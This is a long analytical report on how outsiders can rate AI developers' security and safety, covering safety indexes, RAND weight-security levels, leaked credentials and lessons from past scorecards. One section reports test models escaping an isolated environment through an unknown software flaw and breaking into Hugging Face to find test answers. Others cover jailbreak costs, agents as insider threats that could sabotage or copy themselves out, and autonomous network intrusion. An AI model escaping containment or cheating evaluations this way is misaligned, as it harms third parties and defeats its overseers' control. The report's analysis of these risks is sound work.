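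FAR.AI has also worked with OpenAI, one of the companies it rates. OpenAI says in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey that FAR.AI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier model. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. This doesn't show that the leaderboard favours OpenAI, but the company may have learned from the earlier tests how FAR.AI attacks models. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol could be better prepared for FAR.AI's attacks than for those of an unfamiliar tester.

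### One company, several scores

The ratings can give very different impressions of the same company. The table leaves out the assessment of safety frameworks, which covers promises alone.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, out of 4.3 | White House commitments | Weight security only | Cost of getting past safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 83% | 67% | Above $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 67% | Above $14,000 |
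| Google | 2.01 | 80% | 33% | Under $300 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 0% | Not tested |
| xAI | 0.65 | Did not sign | Did not sign | $58 |

Google is close behind OpenAI in the two broad ratings, but finding a reusable attack on OpenAI's model would cost more than 40 times as much as finding one on Google's. Both results could be right, since a company can publish plenty about its safety work and still have weak safeguards on a particular model. The last column is a much better guide than the broad ratings to how easily a criminal could misuse Gemini.

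Only the weight security scores in the table concern theft of the weights, and they reflect what companies had published by the end of 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, but nobody had tested whether the protections they described would stop an intruder.

### The case for scoring disclosure

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies by making their safety practices visible and easy to compare. There is some evidence that companies respond. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the index's survey for the first time. The number was still five in the next edition, but xAI, which had answered before, did not take part.

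Wang and colleagues cite research which found that a similar index, Ranking Digital Rights' ranking of technology and telecoms companies, gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the companies treated their users better.

A stronger argument is that published commitments let outsiders notice when a company backs away from them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had made their promises to pause development public, so the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could criticize them for weakening those promises.

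Disclosure scores also show how much companies can practically disclose. Wang and colleagues accept companies' objection that publishing details of their security would help attackers, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without much harm. For example, a thief learns little from knowing that a company watches for insider threats. Knowing which actions set off an alarm would be far more useful, but a rater doesn't need to publish that.

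Scores based on companies' own publications are also relatively fair, because each company can see what evidence counts and add to it. A rating that relied on leaks and news reports would be harder on famous companies, because journalists cover them more.

But disclosure can also attract criticism that a company can avoid by not answering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its model finished after staff across the company had started using it. The institute's evidence sheets record no such timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. All three got a C+ for risk assessment, but only OpenAI received a recommendation to assess the risks of internal use earlier. If reviewers treated a missing answer as the worst possible one, companies would have less reason to leave awkward questions blank.

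## How much of an AI developer's security can outsiders see?

Outsiders can scan an AI developer's public servers, find some of its leaked passwords and read what it publishes. They can't see who has access to the model weights, what a contractor can reach or whether anyone would notice a theft. In two serious incidents in 2026, a rating of the developer's public systems would not have covered its weak point.

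### What a developer has to protect

A developer has at least four things worth stealing or misusing: its model weights, its training code, the AI agents it uses internally and its customers' data. Strong protection for one does little to protect the others.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, according to RAND, and most work with a model doesn't require a full copy. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. Training code and the know-how behind it are far smaller, and many more people need them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose techniques are a year behind needs about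 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power for the same result.

Internal agents write code and run experiments, so they have access to systems attackers want to reach. They can also cause harm themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, although the first draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

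Customer data, such as prompts and uploaded files, passes through the systems that run the product. RAND's scales for weights and know-how don't cover this data, so a developer could score well on both scales and still protect it poorly.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the attack |
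|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
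| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The team sizes and budgets that RAND gives for level 3 attackers fit a criminal gang. An insider needs far fewer people and much less money because they already have access. RAND's claims are also weaker for level 5 than for level 4, where it says a system will "likely" stop most attacks at that level. For level 5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

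RAND used interviews with about 30 experts to list measures for each level. At level 2, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops. Level 3 adds a programme to detect insider threats and requires two independent layers of defence. Level 4 requires four layers, and level 5 requires eight layers and a network with no outside connection.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. But some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. So two competent assessors could disagree about whether a developer had reached level 4.

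RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 of its scale was not yet possible. Two later documents build on that scale. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out requirements for level 5, which they want developers to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what it would take to protect know-how from each of RAND's five attackers.

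Outsiders mostly have to guess which of RAND's security levels a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker said that developers' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate. The speaker also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A developer that allowed this would miss one of RAND's level 2 measures.

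Outsiders can more easily find reasons to doubt that a developer meets one of RAND's security levels than confirm that it does. Level 2 includes a bug bounty, and outsiders can see when a developer lacks one. But they can't see whether a developer has level 4's hardware limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the model weights. A missing measure doesn't prove that security is weak, because RAND accepts that a company may reach the same goal in another way.

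### Which attacks leave signs outside?

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. The table groups the main ones by how the attacker gets in, and shows which indicator visible to outsiders comes closest to detecting each weakness.

| Route | Closest outside indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed servers | Outdated software and open ports found by a scan | Unknown flaws, and systems the scan can't reach |
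| Leaked credentials | Keys on public code sites, passwords on criminal forums | What a key opens, and leaks that stay private |
| Insiders | A published programme to detect insider threats | Who has access, and whether the programme works |
| Contractors | The contractor's own security rating | Which contractors the developer uses and what they can reach |
| Suppliers | Known flaws and reported breaches in their products | Which products the developer uses internally |
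| Cloud host | Certificates and hands-on ratings of the host | How the developer has set up its own systems there |
| Physical access | A certificate that covers the building | Whether guards would stop an intruder |

Outsiders can observe an AI developer's own weaknesses directly only through scans and searches for leaked credentials. The other indicators depend on documents or on ratings of another company. Hands-on tests of a cloud host can be very informative, as when they revealed failures of tenant isolation at GPU clouds, but an AI developer that rents whole servers may not face the problems the tester found.

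An outside scan can reveal exposed credentials and badly configured systems, which the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even the weakest attackers could exploit. They thought the same of former employees, staff who fall for a deception, and compromised software suppliers, but a scan reveals little about any of these. The experts were most concerned about spying through people, including employees who talk too freely.

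RAND warns that extra spending on one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. If an attacker can use any of several independent routes, and route *i* works with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose each of the seven routes in the table gives a particular attacker a 5% chance of success, for a total risk of about 30%. The developer fixes every exposed server and leaked credential, which reduces the chances for those two routes to zero, but it neglects its contractors, and the chance of an attack through them rises to 20%. The developer's outside-in rating is now perfect, but its total risk has risen to about 35%.

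Real attacks usually combine several routes, which this simple model leaves out. An attacker may use an exposed server to reach systems the scanner can't see, so fixing that server could block the whole attack. That makes the visible indicators more useful than the example suggests, but they still can't show whether the later steps of an attack would succeed.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer is secure against the most capable attackers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A scorecard that counts reported breaches will therefore mostly count breaches by less careful attackers.

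### Secrets on GitHub

The best published measurement of leaked credentials at AI companies comes from Wiz, a company that sells cloud security. Wiz searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secrets belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. These secrets included passwords and keys that give programs access to other services. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) reports that 65% of the companies had leaked secrets that Wiz could verify.

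The search for leaked secrets went deeper than usual. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*, it covered the code's full change history and copies that users had since deleted. A rater who scanned only the current files would have found fewer leaks, so two raters could grade the same company differently without either making a mistake.

News reports differ on what the 65% refers to. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* applies it to all 50 companies, but 65% of 50 is 32.5. CyberMaterial applies it only to the companies with a detectable presence on GitHub, which would explain why 65% of 50 isn't a whole number. The difference probably changes the count by only a few companies. The study also leaves out Google and Meta, because the Forbes list covers only private companies.

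A yes-or-no indicator such as "has leaked a secret" is unfair to large companies. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of leaking one, a company with 14 employees has a 13% chance of at least one leak, while a company with 500 has a 99% chance. A rater would need to divide the number of leaks by the number of employees or programmers, much as raters divide a host's incidents by its size. The amount of public code is a poor substitute for headcount. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one company with 60 public code repositories had no leaks, while another with 14 members and no public repositories did have leaks.

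The study doesn't establish how close any leak came to exposing model weights. Berkovich told ITPro that some could have exposed training data or even private models (*GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*). Others may not have given access to anything important.

This indicator would be easy to game. A company that deletes a file containing a key may satisfy a shallow scan, but anyone who copied the key can still use it until the company cancels it. Wiz also found that many of the companies had no proper channel for outsiders to report leaks. A rater can easily check for such a channel, and a company that creates one and answers the reports will hear about its mistakes sooner.

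### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a limited test release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

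The group reportedly used the model regularly and without permission, but not for cyberattacks. The reports don't mention any theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity had reached its own systems.

A scan of Anthropic's servers could hardly have revealed this risk, because the group got in through a contractor. The best-known public indicator, the scoring of companies on their White House commitments, would have been reassuring. Most companies got nothing for weight security, and Anthropic was the only one of 16 to earn the point for a programme against insider threats. A contractor with a valid account is much like an insider, but a description of the programme doesn't show whether it covers people employed by another company.

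After the theft at Mercor, a rater could have lowered Mercor's score. To warn about Anthropic too, the rater would have needed to know that Mercor held information about Anthropic and what the stolen files revealed. Companies rarely publish either.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks, and they were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) says they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to find the answers to the test.

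Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets on its platform.

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see the signs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Both can be true if the team found the evidence in OpenAI's systems after Hugging Face's announcement. Either way, OpenAI apparently didn't notice in time to stop the models.

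The table lists weak points from both incidents and whether an outsider could have spotted them in advance.

| Weak point | Visible beforehand? | Whose score might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's access to Mythos Preview | No | Nobody's |
| The earlier theft from Mercor | Yes, after it became known | Mercor's |
| An unknown flaw in software inside OpenAI | No | Nobody's |
| Flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets | Probably only through hands-on testing | Hugging Face's |
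| Public credentials for accounts at four other services | Probably, with a thorough search | The account holders' |
| An unsecured service run by a customer of Modal | Probably | Modal's |

Modal Labs runs other companies' code in its cloud. According to Forlini, Hugging Face later clarified that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure and that the opening belonged to a Modal customer. A rater who matched the address to its owner would probably have blamed Modal, just as raters blame a web host for a reseller's abuse.

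None of the weak points would clearly have lowered Anthropic's or OpenAI's score. A document-based scorecard might have favoured OpenAI, which could truthfully have said that it ran dangerous tests in an isolated environment. Testing whether the isolation would hold required access to the environment and permission to attack it.

A rating that counts breaches would also have lowered the wrong company's score afterwards. Hugging Face was the victim and disclosed the incident within three days of its end. Nobody had broken into OpenAI, so its score might not have changed. Web hosts have separate records for harm they suffer and harm that comes from their networks. AI developers now need something similar, because their agents can attack other companies.

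Scores for safeguards would not have helped either. FAR.AI found no reusable way past the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had weakened the model's refusals for the test. When Hugging Face's team tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an openly available model from Z.ai.

### Why the same defences now protect less

A developer that changes nothing can still become less secure, because attackers get better. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has fairly strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face intrusion,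 never succeeded. The institute had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate above roughly 78% under those conditions. The rate against a real AI developer, with staff watching for intruders, could be far lower.

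The low cost is still worrying. Thesis9 reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The weakest attacker RAND describes has up to $1,000, enough for 20 runs at that price. If each run had a 10% chance of succeeding against a better-defended network, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice, defenders might notice early failures and block later runs. The attacker would also first need a capable model without working safeguards.

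RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, so its lists of measures can go out of date while the definitions stay the same. A developer that follows the 2024 list for level 2 may no longer be able to stop one person with $10,000 and a strong model. An auditor who checks the list would find every measure in place, and a scan would look the same as before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

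Defenders also benefit from better models. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July intrusion and to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A developer that adopts such tools quickly may keep pace with attackers, but an outsider usually can't tell whether it has.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Developers can reasonably keep some details of their security secret. RAND accepts that they can't responsibly share some information with outsiders. The Mythos incident supports this, because the group reportedly used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. But the leak came from another company, so Anthropic's own discretion wasn't enough to protect the information. Developers also shouldn't rely on a defence that fails once someone learns their habits.

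Some defences work nearly as well when attackers know about them. RAND recommends physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as do Thiergart and colleagues. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabit per second, copying them would take about 185 days, even if the developer had published the limit. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would get in the way of legitimate work, so a developer might have to set a looser one.

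Other details are sensitive only for a time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but it didn't name the product until 28 July. Forlini reported the next day that the maker had confirmed a fix. The name could have helped attackers before the fix, but afterwards other customers could use it to work out what to update. A map of the network or a list of employees who can reach the weights stays sensitive for much longer.

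Publishing a standard is safer than publishing how a particular company meets it. The draft for level 5 is public, even though people responsible for security at leading developers helped to write it. But the White House had not published its voluntary AI security framework by early September 2026, when more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked it to do so (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). If a developer said it followed an unpublished framework, outsiders couldn't judge what that required.

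Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. RAND points out that one security team's unusual view of the risks could affect many people outside the company. In OpenAI's statement on the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued more broadly that no single company "working in secret" will solve AI safety.

Independent inspectors can examine secret details without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders get deep but secure access to non-public information to check a developer's claims. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published reviews, based on inside access, that found weaknesses public evidence had not shown. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would welcome evaluators from outside into their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes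 a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for such work.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

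Developers' control over what reviewers publish can make a clean report much less informative. Suppose 40 of 100 reviews find a serious weakness, and developers get the finding removed from half of those 40 reports. Readers then see 80 clean reports, of which 20 (a quarter) omit a serious weakness. Developers could protect sensitive details and keep the reports informative by removing only information an attacker could use and letting reviewers publish the number and severity of unfixed weaknesses.

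## When does a published score lead to real improvement?

Publishing a score can make companies improve, but the evidence is limited. In the best experiment, only the worst performers clearly responded. When the Dutch government publicly pressured web hosts, many of them removed illegal images faster, but some of the websites moved abroad.

### Telling organisations about their spam

More than 90% of spam comes from infected computers that criminals control, so an organisation that sends a lot of it probably has a security problem. He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How would information disclosure influence organizations’ outbound spam volume?*, used this to test whether disclosure improves security. They randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three equal groups:

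- The control group received nothing.
- The private group received emails in January and March 2014 with each organisation's spam volume, its rank within its industry and the addresses that were sending spam.
- The public group received the same information, and learned that anyone could look it up on a website.

On average, neither kind of report made a clear difference over the next six months, but many organisations sent little or no spam to begin with. *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* (2015), an earlier version of the study, estimates that among the quarter that sent the most, public reports reduced spam by about 25% compared with the control group (−0.28 to −0.30 on a natural-log scale). *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, a university summary of the published version by Brooks, puts the reduction at a third and reports that service and technology companies responded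 most.

Private reports had a smaller effect on the worst spammers, and over the full six months that effect could have been chance. But these organisations sent about 15% less spam than the control group in February and April, the months right after the emails, so the private reports may have helped briefly.

The control group matters because spam volumes rise and fall without any intervention. Across all the organisations, the heaviest spammers sent less after the experiment began and the cleanest sent more. A rater who contacted only the worst organisations and saw their scores improve would take credit for some of this natural change.

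The website had only 2,370 visitors, and 79% of them came through direct links, mostly from the emails. Organisations therefore seem to have reacted more to the possibility of exposure than to actual public attention.

He and colleagues measured the outcome with the same two spam lists they used for the rankings, which weakens the experiment. An organisation could have blocked outgoing email from the listed machines without removing the malicious software. Other people would have received less spam, but the criminals would still have controlled the machines. Ranking organisations on one list and measuring the outcome on the other would have been a better test.

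The experiment also can't show whether total spam fell, because criminals could have moved their spam to other infected machines. If some of those machines belonged to the control group, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The exaggeration is probably small, since the larger of the two lists covered more than 8 million addresses in 200 countries.

### AbuseHUB and infected home computers

Nine Dutch internet access providers set up AbuseHUB with the .nl registry and the national research network. It collects reports of infected machines and sends each member the ones about its own network. This is closer to private feedback than to a published scorecard, but researchers judged whether it worked by the usual score for access providers, infected machines per subscriber.

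*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) found that AbuseHUB's members clearly received better data about infections, but the evidence that they cleaned up faster because of it was inconclusive. Dutch access providers were already among the cleanest in a comparison of 60 countries, and their clean-up had begun to speed up before AbuseHUB launched.

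Non-members' share of Dutch infections rose from around 20% in 2010 to 39% in 2015. If there were 100 infections in 2010 and the 20 at non-members stayed constant, members' infections must have fallen from 80 to about 31. Members therefore improved much faster than non-members, but some of this change happened before AbuseHUB existed.

The infections are unlikely to have moved from members to non-members, because an infected home computer normally stays with its owner's access provider, whereas a criminal can move a website to another host in a day.

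The measurements were only partly independent of the data members used to find infections. Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, supplied data to both AbuseHUB and the evaluators, so members could have cleaned up the infections in its reports and missed others. The evaluators also used other sources, including a trap that collects spam.

Some of these sources also become less useful with age. Once researchers take over a botnet's control server, the criminals can't reach the infected machines and the botnet slowly shrinks. A provider's score on that botnet then improves even if it does nothing. Van Eeten and colleagues could partly correct for this by comparing the Netherlands with other countries, where the same botnets were also shrinking.

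Better data didn't always get infected machines cleaned up either. Some providers used to contact a machine's owner only after two independent sources had reported the machine. An infected machine typically has less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources, so this rule prevented action on more than 90% of the reports. A scorecard that gave points for subscribing to more sources would not have revealed the problem.

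### Naming Dutch web hosts

Dutch authorities put more direct pressure on companies that hosted images of child sexual abuse. In 2018 the hosting industry agreed to remove such images within 24 hours of a notice from the national hotline. In June 2020 the justice minister wrote to 17 hosts that, according to a first measurement by Delft University of Technology, had such images on their servers. The minister gave them until September to act.

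Hosts then made far more use of a police-backed service that compares images with known abuse material. In early July it checked 67 million images and found 10,000 matches. By September it had checked 18.2 billion and found almost 7.4 million, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICT companies should do more to remove child sexual abuse from the Internet* (2020). That October the minister publicly named two hosts, NForce and IP Volume. NForce had received almost 94% of the hotline's notices that year.

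Two years later, removal had become much slower overall. *CSAM Hosting Monitor* (Lone, Gañán and van Eeten, 2023) reports that hosts removed 87% of the images within 24 hours in 2021 and only 40% in 2022. The results for the five hosts with the most images in 2022 are more complicated.

| Host | Removed within 24 hours, 2021 | Removed within 24 hours, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Amarutu | About as low as in 2022 | 4% |
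| KnownSRV | 83% | 58% |
| Telegram Messenger (unrelated to the app) | 6% | 87% |
| HostSlim | 38% | 96% |
| NForce | 100% | 78% |

NForce says its own records show 100% for 2022 as well, and suggests the hotline's staff may have seen old copies of pages saved by their browsers. Amarutu had hosted very little of this material before 2022, when it became the largest source. Lone and colleagues don't know why the overall figure fell, but note that many of the slow hosts were new to the problem and had not faced government pressure.

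The removal times are fairly hard to game. The researchers chose which pages to check after the hotline had sent its notices, so a host couldn't know which ones they would choose. The hotline's staff then looked at the pages themselves.

But a host can also improve its record by dropping a customer, as NForce did with image-sharing sites that criminals were abusing. These sites moved to hosts outside the Netherlands, where they may respond to notices more slowly. Some of the material could presumably still be found online, though no longer on NForce's servers.

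More recent figures also suggest that some of the material moved. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and works to remove them, counted 83,037 pages containing them in the Netherlands in 2024 and 33,788 in 2025. In Bulgaria the number rose from 25,180 to 87,959, according to IWF's *Children and victims of child sexual abuse are being ‘failed’, warns charity* (2026). The worldwide total rose from roughly 285,000 (estimated from the Dutch share in 2024) to 310,437.

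The charity thinks monitoring and fast removal probably explain the Dutch decline, and it attributes the Bulgarian increase to a few websites. The figures don't show whether those websites came from the Netherlands, but IWF's *Charity raises alarm over surge in level of child sexual abuse imagery* explains that some sites change countries to avoid removal. One that moved to Poland had previously appeared in more than ten other countries.

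The two sets of figures aren't fully independent, because the charity supplies much of the Dutch hotline's data. The charity's totals can also change when its staff search in different places. Still, a rater who counted only Dutch pages would see a large success and miss that the worldwide count hadn't improved.

### The scorecard its maker withdrew

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, released its *Secure Messaging Scorecard* in 2014. The scorecard rated messaging apps on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider could read users' messages and whether an independent auditor had examined the app's security. EFF wanted to inform users and encourage developers to add protections. It archived the scorecard in 2016 and later wrote that the format had "dangerously oversimplified" the comparison.

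*What is ‘good’ security?*, a book chapter based partly on interviews with EFF staff, explains what went wrong. Each question carried the same weight, so two apps with five ticks each looked about equally secure even if only one had end-to-end encryption, which prevents the provider from reading messages. Security researchers complained that some poor apps looked good because they had ticked every box. Companies also used their ticks to advertise their apps as trustworthy.

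A scorecard for AI developers would have the same problem if it gave equal credit for running a bug bounty and for withstanding an attempt to steal the model weights.

EFF also based some ticks on weak evidence, namely private emails from developers. It couldn't afford to audit the apps itself, and the person who ran the scorecard estimated that auditing 40 apps would have taken a year.

Users misunderstood the results too. Some thought that publishing an app's code made it less secure, but EFF gave a tick for published code because outsiders can check it for flaws. EFF staff worried most about people in countries such as Syria and Egypt, whose safety could depend on choosing the right app.

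EFF considered replacing the table with written descriptions of apps, sorted into several tiers, and leaving the top tier empty because no app was good enough. It eventually gave up on a consumer guide to popular apps because it couldn't describe them clearly and consistently for people with such different needs. For example, a war correspondent in Ukraine and a wealthy resident of San Francisco face different dangers.

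### Choosing which machines to test

A rater can avoid some of these problems by running unannounced tests on machines that customers use. Providers knew ClusterMAX's criteria almost six weeks before testing ended in 2025, which gave them time to prepare their test clusters. The rater should also choose the machines at random, because a provider would presumably pick ones that work well.

Suppose 10% of a GPU cloud's clusters are misconfigured. The chance that a random sample of 20 includes at least one of them is

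1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the provider chooses which cluster the rater inspects and checks it beforehand, the rater may find nothing wrong. The table shows the chance of finding at least one misconfigured cluster in random samples of different sizes.

| Clusters tested | If 10% are misconfigured | If 1% are misconfigured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

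Random sampling is therefore good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently. If a provider sets up every cluster in a data centre from the same template, the clusters may all have the same fault, and testing 20 of them reveals little more than testing one. So the rater should spread the sample over different data centres and services.

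Quick checks of 20 clusters could cost $480 in total. Nanos and colleagues say their free program checks a cluster's software within minutes, and renting one server with eight GPUs for an hour costs $24 at $3 per GPU-hour. Twenty thorough five-day tests, at about $11,500 each, would cost about $230,000. A rater on a limited budget could check many clusters quickly and test a few thoroughly.

Newly rented machines may also have more recent software than machines customers have used for a year. To cover older machines, the rater could ask existing customers to run the program and share the results. But customers who volunteer may be more careful than others, and a check that does more than read software versions could disrupt their work.

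### How much to keep secret

Keeping some tests secret, as FAR.AI does with some of its attacks on AI models, makes it harder for a company to fix only what the rater checks. But the company then has less guidance on what to improve, and can't easily challenge a result if it never sees the evidence.

The Dutch hosting data shows why companies need to see the evidence at some point. In 2021 IP Volume compared the researchers' records with its own and found that some notices were missing, a fault that affected every host. Lone and colleagues corrected it, and the five hosts with the most images stayed the same. They then checked their data with other hosts and recommended that future researchers do the same.

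A reasonable compromise is to publish the required result in advance and keep the methods secret until after the test. The rater can then show each company its own results and use different methods next time.

Changing the tests makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose a cloud provider passes 90% of the tests one year and 70% the next. Its security may have got worse, or the tests may have become harder. The rater can check which by repeating some old tests that it never disclosed. If the provider still passes 90% of those, the new tests are probably harder.

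### Who should pay for the tests?

A rater whose income comes from the companies it rates has a reason to please them, as auditors do. Public funding avoids this, but only if there is enough of it. The US government funded the spam experiment, and He et al. propose a government-sponsored body that would rate organisations regularly, though they warn that it could be expensive.

Public money can also create conflicts of interest. The Dutch economics ministry helped pay for AbuseHUB and then commissioned the evaluation, so it presumably hoped for a good result. The researchers still called the evidence inconclusive. A government that relies on an AI developer for military or intelligence work would have a stronger reason to avoid an embarrassing result.

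Rated companies could instead pay a compulsory fee to an independent body that chooses the rater, so they couldn't switch to a more lenient one. The body would need protection from industry pressure, and small companies might struggle to afford the fee.

### Showing uncertainty and blocked tests

Suppose a rater checks 20 clusters at each of two clouds and finds one misconfigured at cloud A and four at cloud B. This fourfold difference could easily be chance. Even if all 20 clusters checked at a cloud pass, up to about 14% of its clusters could plausibly be misconfigured, because at that rate 20 clusters would all pass about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A score with an error range would show this uncertainty and stop companies from gaining or losing customers over differences that could be chance.

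But ranges are harder to understand and may put less pressure on companies. A rater could group companies with similar scores into the same tier, but then a company just below a boundary would have a strong reason to game the score.

Blocked tests should widen the published range. Suppose the rater chooses 20 clusters, but the provider allows access to only ten, one of which is misconfigured. The misconfiguration rate is 10% if the rater counts only the tested clusters, but the rate among all 20 could be anywhere from 5% (if the untested ten are fine) to 55% (if all of them are misconfigured). Publishing that range gives the provider a reason to allow the remaining tests.

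The Dutch government went further with IP Volume, naming the company even though researchers couldn't measure how quickly it removed images in 2020. IP Volume had not cooperated and had put technical and other obstacles in the way of the hotline's notices. The government explained why it had no figure and announced that future measurements would focus on the company.

Missing data isn't always the company's fault, however, so raters should record the reason where they know it.

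### Checking scores against later incidents

Comparing scores with later incidents can reveal gaming, but it works best with incident data that the rater didn't use in the score. Holding that data back means the published score is based on less information.

Even a good match doesn't show that total harm fell, as the Dutch hosting figures illustrate. For abuse, the rater needs to follow websites and customers that leave a provider. For break-ins, it would help to know whether attackers chose other victims, but this is much harder to find out.

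### What this would require at a GPU cloud and an AI developer

A rater can do much of this at a GPU cloud as an ordinary customer, but almost none of it at an AI developer without legal authority or the developer's permission.

| Design choice | Access needed at a GPU cloud | Access needed at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced checks | A customer account under another name | Permission to inspect and attack internal systems at short notice |
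| Random samples | A list of clusters in use, and customers' consent | Complete lists of servers that hold the weights and accounts that can reach them |
| Secret tests | A customer account and permission to test | An agreement not to tell the security team the methods |
| Recording blocked tests | A record of rentals and tests the provider refused | A record of every system the inspectors asked to see |
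| Comparison with incidents | Reports from the cloud and its customers | Confidential records of incidents and near misses |

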